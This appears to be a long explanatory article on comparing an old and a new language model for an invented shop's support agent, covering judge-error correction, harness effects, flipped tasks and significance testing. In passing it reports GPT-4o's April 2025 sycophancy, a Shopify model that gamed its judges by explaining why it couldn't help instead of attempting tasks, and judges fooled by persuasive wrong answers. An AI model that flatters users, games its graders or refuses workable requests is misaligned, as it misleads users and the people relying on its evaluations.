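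Suppose the shop's judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, and it passes 75% of the old model's replies and 80% of the new one's. Correcting for the judge's errors gives 0.55 / 0.70, or about 79%, for the old model and 0.60 / 0.70, or about 86%, for the new one. The uncorrected rates were too low for both models and showed a gain of five points instead of about seven.

The direction of the error depends on the true rate. A judge with these accuracy figures understates any true rate above two-thirds, because it wrongly fails a tenth of the good replies, and these outnumber the bad replies it wrongly passes. Below two-thirds, it overstates the rate because its wrong passes outnumber its wrong fails.

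The calculation assumes the judge is equally accurate on both models, but the new model's wrong answers may be more persuasive. For example, it might refuse a refund by quoting the wrong clause of the returns policy in a clear and friendly paragraph, where the old model gave a muddled explanation. If the judge catches only 57% of the new model's bad replies, the gain disappears.

| Invented support agent | Old model | New model, judge equally accurate | New model, judge more easily fooled |
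|---|---|---|---|
| Observed pass rate | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Corrected pass rate | 79% | 86% | 79% |

In the last case, each model gives about 157 good replies and 43 bad ones out of 200. The judge passes roughly 9 of the old model's bad replies and 18 of the new model's. Those nine or ten extra passes account for all of the apparent improvement.

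Ansari and colleagues cite an experiment in which long medical answers kept their high scores even when the researchers paired them with unrelated questions. Shopify had a more extreme problem when it trained a model to score well with its judges. The model learned to explain why it couldn't help with difficult requests instead of attempting them. Shopify had to update the judges to detect such behaviour, which raised their average correlation with human judgments from 0.66 to 0.75.

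*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the correction can make a comparison of two models less accurate when it uses the same sensitivity and specificity for both. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. A Mistral judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same sensitivity and specificity put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

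Measuring the judge separately for each model removed the false certainty, but the resulting interval, from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, was too wide to be useful. It was so wide because the correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad answers equally often. For the Mistral judge on Gemma's answers, this value was only 0.09, so dividing by it greatly magnified small measurement errors. In the shop's example, it is 0.70 for the old model and 0.47 for the new one. The lower value is still usable, but the drop means the judge is worse at telling good answers from bad ones when grading the new model.

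Another method, PPI++, starts from the pass rate in the labelled sample and adjusts it using the judge's verdicts on the rest. The adjustment is smaller when the judge is less informative. On the biology questions, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of the lead, about 15 points, was badly wrong. When a judge is this poor, the shop would do better to have people grade the answers or to make a weaker claim.

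Lee and colleagues argue that the same figures can be used for different test sets if the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. Fiedler's results give good reason not to assume this for a new model, so the shop should label some replies from each model every time it upgrades.

The sample also needs enough bad replies. If 80% of replies are good, a random 100 will contain only about 20 bad ones, and the difference between a specificity of 0.80 and one of 0.57 will be about five replies. The staff can look for extra failures, but they shouldn't search only among replies that the judge failed. That sample would contain none of the bad replies the judge passed, so the judge's specificity would look perfect. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten good and ten bad answers first, then using the judge's error rates on them to decide which kind to label more of. In one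 of their examples, it took about 200 labelled answers to narrow the confidence interval to ten points, even with unlimited answers graded by the judge.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

All of this helps to grade faults that somebody has already written down. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update with a fault that none of its release tests measured.

The update was to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed the update. OpenAI ran offline evaluations of mathematics, programming, conversation and personality, along with safety tests. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their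 ratings and behaviour with those of other users.

The offline results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't name the fault as *sycophancy*, the habit of pleasing people by agreeing with and flattering them. Some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it, but no test in the release process measured it.

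OpenAI gave the numbers more weight than the testers' unease and released the update. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

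The cause seems to have been several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to approve of replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Users' preference for agreement also helps explain why the A/B test gave no warning, since it measured whether users liked the replies.

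The New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. According to a passage from its investigation quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, but the company overruled it when A/B tests showed users kept coming back. OpenAI's own account is milder and describes a difficult decision based on positive signals from users. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the investigation, dates one of the first signs of trouble to March, a month before the update, when OpenAI's leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Restoring the earlier version therefore probably didn't remove the whole problem.

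OpenAI called the release "the wrong call" and announced several changes:

- Problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination can now block a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results are good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the release process.
- Hands-on testing carries more weight in the final decision, and some updates may first go to volunteers who want to give feedback.
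- The company will announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

### When an impression should stop a release

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a comment on OpenAI's account, Willison (2025) says the company's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule hands-on checks. Hindsight makes this easy to agree with. Cases where a tester felt uneasy and the model turned out to be fine are rarely made public, so this example doesn't show how often testers' unease is justified.

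Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, notes that models often feel strange and that it can be very hard to identify what is wrong with them. Lambert also explains why measurements usually outweigh such impressions. OpenAI had something like hundreds of measurements, and it is easy to assume that so many cover everything important. Jessica, in *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets*, a post on a statistics blog, doubts that experts' impressions are stable or indicate much about how risky an update is. The criteria drift that Shankar and colleagues observed gives some support to that doubt.

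A rough calculation suggests how much weight to give a tester's impression. Suppose one update in ten has a serious hidden fault, and a tester feels that something is off with 90% of the faulty updates but also with 30% of the sound ones. Out of 100 updates, the tester will flag 9 faulty ones and 27 sound ones, so a flagged update has a one-in-four chance of being faulty. That is too low to justify cancelling the release, but easily high enough to justify delaying it a few days to investigate. If two testers flag the same update independently, the chance rises to one in two. To keep their judgments independent, they have to write down their impressions before they talk, or one may just repeat the other's.

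During the delay, the team can try to make the impression testable. Suppose a support manager in the shop feels that the new model is "a bit too nice". She reads 40 pairs of transcripts without knowing which model wrote them and marks the sentences that bother her. In most of them, the agent agrees with a claim it hasn't checked, such as that the courier threw the parcel over a fence. The team can add this behavior to the rubric, and the staff can count how often each model does it.

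The shop should ask graders to look for the specific fault. If it asked its customers which reply they preferred, many would choose the one that took their side, and the test would repeat OpenAI's mistake. The graders should also read whole conversations, because ten agreeable replies in a row are harmful even if a single one may be harmless.

If the search finds nothing, the shop can reasonably release the new model, starting with a small share of its customers. How thoroughly it should search first depends on what could go wrong. Odd phrasing is easy to fix after release, but an agent that encourages angry customers to act on impulse can do harm that switching back to the old model won't undo. In that case, a concrete example from one tester is enough to stop the release until someone has explained it.

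## Comparing the old and the new model

Suppose the invented shop's agent passed 167 of its 200 tasks in the spring. In the autumn the provider releases a new model, which passes 165. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because since the spring the shop has tightened its returns policy, replaced the order-lookup tool and made two graders stricter. When an engineer reruns the old model in the same week as the new one, the old model passes only 156. The new model is therefore nine tasks ahead, and the eleven tasks the old model has lost since the spring are a separate problem.

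A comparison that avoids this mistake has five steps:

1. Record the version of everything that can affect a score.
2. Rerun the old model now, and ignore its old score.
3. Swap the model and leave everything else alone.
4. Adapt the prompts and harness to the new model, and run it again.
5. Run the old model with the same adaptations.

Many teams stop after the third step or skip the fifth, and either shortcut can lead to the wrong decision.

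### Changing only the model

The record should include the model's exact name, its effort setting, the prompt, the tool descriptions, the harness, the tasks and the graders. For the shop, it should also include two other language models, the judge and the one that plays the customer. If the simulated customer moves to a newer model in the same week, it may explain its problem more clearly, and that alone may raise the agent's score.

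The model named in a request isn't always the one that answers. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that independent testers found that Claude Fable 5 refused some test prompts or passed them to the less capable Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%. A team comparing Opus 4.8 with Fable 5 on such tasks would largely be comparing Opus 4.8 with itself. The test runner should therefore log which model produced each reply, if the provider reveals it.

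The shop should rerun the old model alongside the new one, ideally alternating between them, so that a temporary slowdown at the provider or a fault in the test database affects both. It has to do this before the provider retires the old model. After that, the shop can regrade stored transcripts but can't run the old model on a new task or in a repaired harness.

Some new models reject settings that the old model accepted, so the engineer can't always swap only the model. In that case, the engineer should make the smallest change that gets the requests accepted and record it. The engineer should also set the effort level explicitly in the requests to both models.

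### Adapting the harness for both models

Some lines that the shop's engineers added to the prompt to correct the old model's mistakes may worsen the new model's performance. An instruction to "always double-check the order number" might stop the old model from guessing but make a more careful new model ask for the number twice.

Larger parts of a harness can go out of date as well. In Frontier Systems' *Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic*, a podcast episode about long-running programming agents, Rajasekaran discusses why Claude Sonnet 4.5 benefited from context resets while Opus 4.5 needed only *compaction*. A reset starts the agent again with a clean memory, whereas in compaction the harness summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary. A team that kept the resets after upgrading would be maintaining code that the new model no longer needed.

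The shop might give its engineers three days to adapt the product. They would remove old workarounds one at a time, apply the provider's advice for the new model and read failed transcripts. The shop would then run its 60 reserved tasks to check whether the changes also help on tasks the engineers hadn't worked on. LangChain's *Better Harness* describes a similar check for a system that improves a harness automatically, because prompting that system to avoid overfitting "isn't perfect".

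Finally, the engineers run the old model in the adapted harness. The results fill a table with two rows and two columns:

| Invented support agent: tasks passed, of 200 | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Existing harness | 156 | 165 |
| Adapted harness | 170 | 181 |

Each cell answers a practical question:

- The old model in the existing harness shows what customers get today.
- The new model in the existing harness shows what they would get if the shop changed one line of code tonight, perhaps because the old model is about to disappear.
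- The new model in the adapted harness shows what they could get after three days' work.
- The old model in the adapted harness shows how much of the improvement the shop could have without switching.

The finished upgrade completes 25 more tasks than today's product. Adapting the harness accounts for 14 of them, and the shop can have those on the old model by next week. The new model adds 9 tasks in the existing harness and 11 in the adapted one. A team that compared only today's product with the finished upgrade would credit the new model with all 25. If the new model costs three times as much, the shop should weigh that price against 11 tasks, not 25.

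The two rows won't always agree so well. On CORE-Bench, moving from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 lowered the score by nine points in one harness and raised it by 36 in the other. When that happens, no single number describes how much better the new model is, and the shop should compare each model in the harness that suits it best.

That is also the fairest comparison when the adapted harness suits the new model but hurts the old one. The old model has usually had months of tuning already, but nobody may have looked at its prompt for a while. Spending an extra day on that prompt reduces the risk of paying for an upgrade that the shop doesn't need.

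### How far a harness can move a score

ARC-AGI-3 shows unusually clearly how much this can matter. It is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions, so an agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score depends on how many moves the agent needs compared with people.

GPT-5.6 Sol had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics but scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The mismatch made OpenAI's staff suspicious, so they read the model's attempts. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the model's confusion to the benchmark's official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters,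 the harness also deleted the oldest messages, so the model lost its early moves too.

OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and using compaction instead of deletion. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. It needed less reasoning before each move because it could use its earlier reasoning. The result combines the two changes, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

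OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but the benchmark's organisers later found a similar effect. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for a newer model in two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every provider and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other, called the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's reasoning and uses compaction. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter.

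Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% and 100%, according to ARC Prize's results as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Together, the four scores make a real version of the shop's table:

| ARC-AGI-3 score | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Standard harness | 62.7% | 70.3% |
| Harness adapted to OpenAI's models | 99.9% | 100% |

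Changing the harness raised the older model's score by about 37 points and the newer model's by about 30. Changing the model raised the score by about eight points in the standard harness and by almost nothing in the adapted one, where the older model's score left no room for improvement. A team that ran GPT-6 Astra in the standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra in the adapted one would have seen a 37-point gain and could have attributed all of it to the upgrade.

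ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because a shared, minimal interface lets it compare providers like for like, and because it believes a truly general AI should not need special help. It now publishes both scores and labels each one. François Chollet, who devised the benchmark, told The Decoder that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue", which he accepts as long as the settings and cost are clearly reported.

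The Decoder's article says that Sol's 38.3% beat the 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but the comparison was unequal. Only Sol used the new settings, and the two scores also appear to come from different sets of games, since Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness and 7.8% on the leaderboard. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, then reported 99.95% for Opus 5 in its own software. So the ranking of the two models depended heavily on who had last worked on the harness.

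A product team has less reason than ARC Prize to care about equal conditions between providers, because it wants to know how well each model can do in the best product the team could reasonably build. It also shouldn't expect gains as large as these, since the puzzle games run for hundreds of moves and the agent has to learn the rules as it goes. A refund conversation might last eight messages and never come near the length at which compaction starts. Discarded reasoning could still matter to the shop, because the agent might check the returns policy in its second message and no longer have its conclusion by the fifth. An engineer can find out in a few minutes whether the harness sends that reasoning back.

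### Equal effort and equal cost

"Medium" effort isn't a fixed amount of computing, so the old and new models may use different amounts when both are set to it. ARC Prize's full results for GPT-6 Astra show that the right setting can even be the opposite of what a cautious buyer would expect.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
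|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The highest effort level cost the least in both harnesses, probably because an agent that reasons more before each move needs fewer moves. In the standard harness, low effort did worse than no reasoning at all. The effort setting changed scores by up to 45 points in the standard harness, but by only about three in the other. Testing only at medium effort would have shown a 60-point gap between the harnesses, compared with 36 points at maximum effort.

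The shop therefore has to measure cost instead of inferring it from the setting. It can run both models in the adapted harness at several effort levels:

| Invented support agent | Tasks passed, of 200 | Cost per conversation | Slowest typical reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, medium | 170 | €0.04 | 9 seconds |
| Old model, high | 175 | €0.10 | 17 seconds |
| New model, low | 173 | €0.04 | 8 seconds |
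| New model, medium | 181 | €0.12 | 15 seconds |
| New model, high | 184 | €0.21 | 31 seconds |

The new model is 11 tasks ahead of the old one at medium effort and nine ahead at high effort. When both cost €0.04, it is only three ahead. If the shop can't spend more than it does now, the three-task difference is the relevant one, and it may be too small to justify the work of switching. If the shop can spend €0.12, it can get the score of 181. The new model scores highest at high effort, but it then exceeds the shop's limit of twenty seconds per reply.

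Posit's bluffbench (2026) tests whether models can read a chart correctly when it contradicts what they would expect. The best score rose from 9% for a model released in March 2025 to 73% for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. But Posit says most of its users can't afford to use a model as expensive as Fable 5 for every data-analysis conversation, and it expects to use the test mainly to find the cheapest model that reads charts reliably. Gemini 3.5 Flash had scored 67% a month earlier, so the last six points may not be worth the price.

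### Losses behind a better average

In the existing harness, the shop's new model passed nine more tasks than the old one. It gained 19 tasks and lost ten, eight of them in the regression set. A task that one model passes and the other fails is called a *flip*. The list of flips shows which tasks were gained and lost, which the two totals don't. Some flips are due to chance, since each model tried each task only once.

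Yu and colleagues counted such losses passage by passage when they upgraded their judge models. With the direct prompt, upgrading from Gemini 3.1 to 3.5 Flash Lite lost correct grades on nearly 6% of passages but gained them on about 11%. Upgrading from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash lost them on only 2.3%.

The largest loss with that prompt was between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini, where the newer model appears to have lost nearly half of the grades that the older one got right. The paper describes the loss as 28.0% of the older model's correct grades, but its figures are consistent only if the 28% is a share of all passages. The older model was right on about 58% of passages, so losing 28% of those would have lowered accuracy by at most 16 percentage points, and accuracy fell by about 21.

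More complicated prompts tended to lose more in small updates. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.5 Flash, losses were 4.8% with the direct prompt and 11.5% with the rubric. Yu and colleagues suggest that a slight change at one step of a long procedure can alter the final grade. To rule out noise, they ran each Gemini Flash model three times and found that average accuracy hardly changed. This only partly rules out noise, because individual grades can change while the average stays the same, which is the paper's main point.

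Averages can also combine qualities that should be kept separate. *ReCatcher* (Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares the Python code written by a current model and its possible replacement. The tool reports separately on correctness, which it checks with unit tests; on errors and poor style, which the program Pylint finds without running the code; and on how much time and memory the code needs.

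GPT-4o did up to 50% worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo on missing declarations and imports, where a program uses something without first defining or loading it. Code from the cheaper GPT-4o Mini did up to 80% worse on running time than code from GPT-4o. Readability and maintainability changed little. These are the worst cases from models that are now old, so the sizes of the differences are little help in predicting the effect of a current upgrade, but the same problems are still worth checking for. A missing import stops a program at once, but a harness could add many missing imports automatically. Slow code can pass every unit test and reach customers before anyone notices.

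*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) turns this into a release rule. The company writes a "production contract", a list of things the product must do, with a threshold for each. It then groups its tests by risk and scores each group separately. A "compatibility gate" compares each group's score with its threshold and sends the upgrade for review if any group falls short. In the paper's example of a programming assistant, database code needs a pass rate above 95%, structured output must always follow the required format, and security tests must find no violations.

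The researchers tried the idea on seven Claude models, running each of 25 prompts three to five times. Database and authentication code stayed fairly stable between models, but results varied more on tasks that required JSON, a strict format for passing data between programs. Claude Opus 4.5 wrapped some output in extra information, and some models returned an empty result because of security concerns. Like GPT-4's formatting marks in 2023, many of these changes could break the software that reads the output.

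The trial was small, and the paper gives no pass rates. The researchers worked by hand through Claude's website, which doesn't show exact versions. When a function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, they suspected an unannounced change by Anthropic, but ordinary variation between runs could explain it equally well. Requiring a model to pass every time is also a weak test when there are few runs, because a model that breaks the format in 1% of replies will get through five runs without a fault 95% of the time. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they set their thresholds by intuition.

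### Reading the transcripts of flipped tasks

With ten losses and 19 gains, the shop can read every flip in an afternoon. The most efficient way is to put the two models' transcripts side by side and look for the first point where they part. Suppose the engineer finds these causes for the ten losses:

- In six, the new model asked whether the customer would prefer a replacement, and the simulated customer had no answer.
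- In two, the agent did the right thing, but a grader rejected its wording.
- In one, it applied the wrong clause of the returns policy.
- In one, it issued a refund without checking the customer's identity.

A line in the prompt or an instruction for the simulated customer would probably fix the first six. The next two were grading errors, not losses, so the shop should repair the grader and regrade both models. Only the last two show the new model performing worse, and the identity check matters far more than the other nine combined.

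A large suite may have too many flips to read by hand. On one dataset, Yu and colleagues found 4,933 losses between the Gemini Flash models with the direct prompt and 6,854 with the rubric. For each loss, they gave Gemini 3.8 Flash the query, the passage, the human grade and both models' reasoning, and asked it to find where the newer model had gone wrong. With the direct prompt, 31.3% of the losses came from focusing too much on a single detail and 4.6% from output in the wrong format. With the rubric, 18.3% came from a final score that contradicted sound reasoning. This breakdown is useful because a formatting error needs a different fix from a misunderstanding.

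The researchers checked 50 of these classifications by hand and agreed with them. But they told the model that the newer version was wrong and asked only why, so it would supply a plausible reason even if the human grade was mistaken. A company that copies the method should also let the model answer that the new reply was right, or that it can't tell.

Gains can be misleading, as losses can. An agent may have looked up a known fix instead of solving the bug, so Cursor recommends deciding beforehand what the test should measure and auditing transcripts for unexpected ways of reaching the answer.

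Marius Buleandra describes a subtler case, in which a new model scored nine points higher than the old one on a data-analysis test. The agent in such a test answers questions by writing queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. Much of the gain came from LIMIT clauses, which set the maximum number of rows a query returns. These clauses happened to avoid a defect in the harness.

For example, a harness might fail whenever a result is longer than 1,000 rows. A model that queries a whole sales table would then get an error, while a model that habitually adds "LIMIT 100" would get an answer. The second model would score higher even if it were no better at analysing data, and a team that looked only at the totals might pay more for it or start trusting it with harder questions.

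The gain was still real for users of the product as it stood, who would have had more questions answered. The habit may even be good practice, since small results are cheaper and quicker to read. But once someone repairs the defect, which only the transcripts revealed, the old model could recover much of the difference without an upgrade. The team can only find out by making the repair and running both models again, which fills in the cell for the old model in the improved harness.

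### Making the decision

The shop now has four scores, a cost for each setting, and a list of flips with their causes. It can reasonably make one of four decisions.

| Decision | When the results support it | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | The new model is better in the harness the shop will actually use, meets every fixed requirement and stays within the limits on cost and speed. Its remaining losses are rare and minor. | The shop should keep the old model's prompt and settings so that it can switch back. |
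| Switch for some requests | Gains and losses fall in different kinds of request, and software can tell these apart before the agent replies. | The shop has to maintain two sets of prompts, and some requests will go to the wrong model. |
| Adapt first | The losses come mostly from prompts, tools, output format or graders, and early repairs are working. | The work needs a deadline, especially if the old model has a retirement date. |
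| Stay | The new model breaks a fixed requirement that the harness can't enforce, or the old model does about as well in the improved harness for less money. | The shop should still release the harness improvements on the old model. |

On the first day, the invented shop should adapt before switching models. Most of its losses had simple causes, but it couldn't release an agent that might skip an identity check. After three days of work, the refund tool is blocked until the check is done, and the score is 181 against 170. The shop can then switch to the new model at medium effort if it is willing to pay €0.12 per conversation.

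Splitting requests between the two models is attractive when the new one is expensive. The shop could send order lookups, which both models handle well, to the old model and complicated refund disputes to the new one. This works only if the shop can recognise a dispute from its first message, and "it's broken again" might be either a simple refund request or the third message in a long quarrel. The shop should test the whole arrangement, including the software that sorts the requests, because adding up each model's score on its own share would ignore sorting errors.

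A shop can stay on an old hosted model only until the provider retires it. If the shop stays, it should save the transcripts of the tasks the new model failed and rerun those tasks on the next release. If the old model is retired before then, the shop has to compare the replacements with each other, including those from other providers.

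## Telling a real change from chance

A year later, the invented shop faces another upgrade, and its suite of 200 tasks is now harder. It runs each task once on each model in the same harness. The old model passes 150 tasks and the new one passes 160. There are 24 gains and 14 losses, so both models pass 136 tasks and both fail 26. The new model is five percentage points ahead, and the shop has to decide how much of that lead is real.

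### Two sources of chance

Some of the lead may come from which tasks happen to be in the suite. Customers send thousands of different requests, and another 200 tasks written in the same way might have suited the old model better. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives an example in which one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. Even if each model always gives the same answer to the same question, the second isn't reliably better, because a fresh set of 100 questions would typically move a score by about five.

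The rest comes from variation between trials. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran programming agents ten times each on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. With nothing changed between runs, an agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent and its settings. Setting the temperature (the amount of randomness in how a model picks its words) to zero didn't remove the variation, partly because rounding in the hardware differs from run to run.

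In one task, two runs of the same model at temperature zero produced identical text for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

Running more trials of the same tasks doesn't show how a model would do on tasks the shop hasn't written. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes an extreme design, with 52 runs of a single programming task for each pairing of agent and model. This design measures variation between trials very closely, but it can't show how the agents would do on a different task.

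If the regression set is a fixed list of requests that the product must handle, the company needs to allow only for chance variation between trials, because it is asking about those requests alone. To predict how the product will perform for customers in general, it also has to allow for chance in which requests were included in the set.

### The standard error

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the score that an unlimited supply of similar tasks would give. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out the method for language models by treating the tasks in a suite as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population. For a pass rate *p* on *n* unrelated tasks, each run once:

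standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The standard error covers both sources of chance. It is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200), or 3.1 points, for the old model and 2.8 points for the new one. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the interval around the old model's 75% runs from 69% to 81%.

The formula assumes that the tasks are a random sample. The shop built much of its suite from complaints, so the interval applies to requests chosen the same way, which may be harder than ordinary traffic. Adding more tasks also won't fix errors made by a judge model.

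If the shop knew only the two totals, it would have to treat them as separate samples. The standard error of the difference would then be √(3.1² + 2.8²), or about 4.2 points, and the interval would run from 3 points behind to 13 points ahead.

### Comparing the models task by task

Treating the totals as separate samples wastes information. Both models tend to pass the easy tasks and fail the hard ones, so a suite that happens to be easy raises both scores, and much of that luck cancels out in the difference. To use this, the shop scores each gain as +1, each loss as −1 and each task where the models agree as 0, and then calculates the standard error of the average:

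standard error of the difference = √(gains + losses − (gains − losses)² / *n*) / *n*

With 24 gains and 14 losses, the standard error is √37.5 / 200, or about 3.1 points. The interval narrows to between 1 point behind and 11 points ahead, and this requires only keeping the result of every task.

The figure is the same as the standard error of the old model's score. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the two figures are close on most benchmarks, so a team can roughly estimate its margin of error before it runs the new model.

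A test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947 uses only the flips. If the models were equally good, gains and losses would be equally likely. McNemar's statistic is (gains − losses)² / (gains + losses), which here is 100/38, or about 2.6. This is below the 3.84 needed for statistical significance, which by convention means that equally good models would produce a result at least as extreme less than 5% of the time.

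*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends an exact version that calculates the coin-toss probability directly. In 38 fair tosses, one side or the other comes up at least 24 times about 14% of the time. The shop would have needed a split of at least 26 to 12 to get below 5%. Kübler and colleagues test only for losses, so they count only one side, which halves the percentage. A team may do that only if it chose the direction before seeing the results.

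The 14% is easy to misread as the probability that the models are equally good. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) favours Bayesian methods partly because they give the probability that one model is better. To apply a simple version to flips, the shop starts by treating every possible share of gains as equally likely. After 24 gains and 14 losses, the probability that the new model is better is about 95%. That sounds far more encouraging than "not significant", though the data are the same. The 95% also depends on the starting assumption, and a team that has seen many upgrades make little difference should start out more sceptical. The evidence favours the new model but leaves a real chance that it is no better.

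The number of flips alone doesn't show whether a model has become less accurate. Kübler and colleagues compared a model's answers with those of several compressed versions of it. Rerunning the original model flipped 1.3% of about 25,000 answers. One compressed version flipped 8.7% and was no less accurate, while another flipped 9.0% and was clearly worse, because more of its answers flipped from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

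### How many tasks and how many trials

*Power* is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when that difference exists. If the new model is truly five points better, a single run of the shop's 200 tasks has a power of only about 37%. Runs that reach significance will also exaggerate the gain, because at this rate of flips the observed lead must be at least about seven points to be significant.

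Miller gives a formula for the number of tasks. For 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate:

tasks needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the task-by-task differences / (difference to detect)²

The shop's variance is 38/200 − 0.05², or 0.1875, so it needs 7.85 × 0.1875 / 0.0025, or about 590 tasks, to detect a five-point difference. Detecting half that difference takes four times as many tasks. In Miller's own example, which uses different assumptions, detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions.

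Instead of writing 390 more tasks, the shop can run each task several times. This reduces the variation between trials but not the variation from task selection, so the shop needs to know how large each part is. It can find out by running the old model twice. Suppose 25 of the 200 tasks, or 12.5%, come out differently the second time. If the new model is equally variable, variation between trials accounts for 0.125 of the 0.1875 variance, and task selection accounts for the remaining 0.0625. With *k* trials per task, the variance becomes 0.0625 + 0.125/*k*.

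| Trials per task, for each model | Standard error of the difference, 200 tasks | Smallest difference detected with 80% power, 200 tasks | Tasks needed to detect five points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 points | 8.6 points | 590 |
| 3 | 2.3 points | 6.4 points | 330 |
| 5 | 2.1 points | 5.9 points | 275 |
| 10 | 1.9 points | 5.4 points | 235 |
| Unlimited | 1.8 points | 5.0 points | 200 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few trials of each task. For a fixed number of conversations, adding new tasks lowers the standard error more than repeating old ones. It is 2.3 points for 200 tasks run three times, and would be 1.8 for 600 tasks run once. But repeats need only computing time, while somebody has to write and check each new task.

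The assumption that trials cause most of the noise in a comparison usually holds, according to Wang, because the same questions are hard for models of similar ability. In one comparison on SWE-bench Verified, between two models trained from the same starting point, the standard error from task selection was only about a sixth of the standard error from trials. At low temperatures, task selection can cause more noise than trials. Wang's data also come only from tests with right and wrong answers, so a team should measure both sources of noise on its own product.

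Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier results. Doing so changes the behaviour under test, and it can turn noise that repeated runs would average out into differences between tasks, which remain however many times each task is run. A task that the agent passes 60% of the time may become one it nearly always passes, and a task it passes 40% of the time may become one it nearly always fails.

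Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes about 36. These numbers may not account for all the noise, because they apply to repeated runs on the same 500 tasks, and an improvement found on those tasks might not appear on others.

### Related tasks

Five trials of each of 200 tasks produce 1,000 results, but those results aren't all independent. If the shop put *n* = 1,000 into the formula, it would get a standard error of 1.4 points when the true figure is 2.1. Miller recommends averaging the trials of each task first and then treating the 200 averages as the data.

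Different tasks can be related too. An engineer who needs more refund tasks may create them from one real conversation by changing the product, the price and the customer's mood. If the new model gets the returns policy wrong, it will probably fail all the variants. Statisticians call such a group a *cluster*. Miller found that accounting for clusters tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage.

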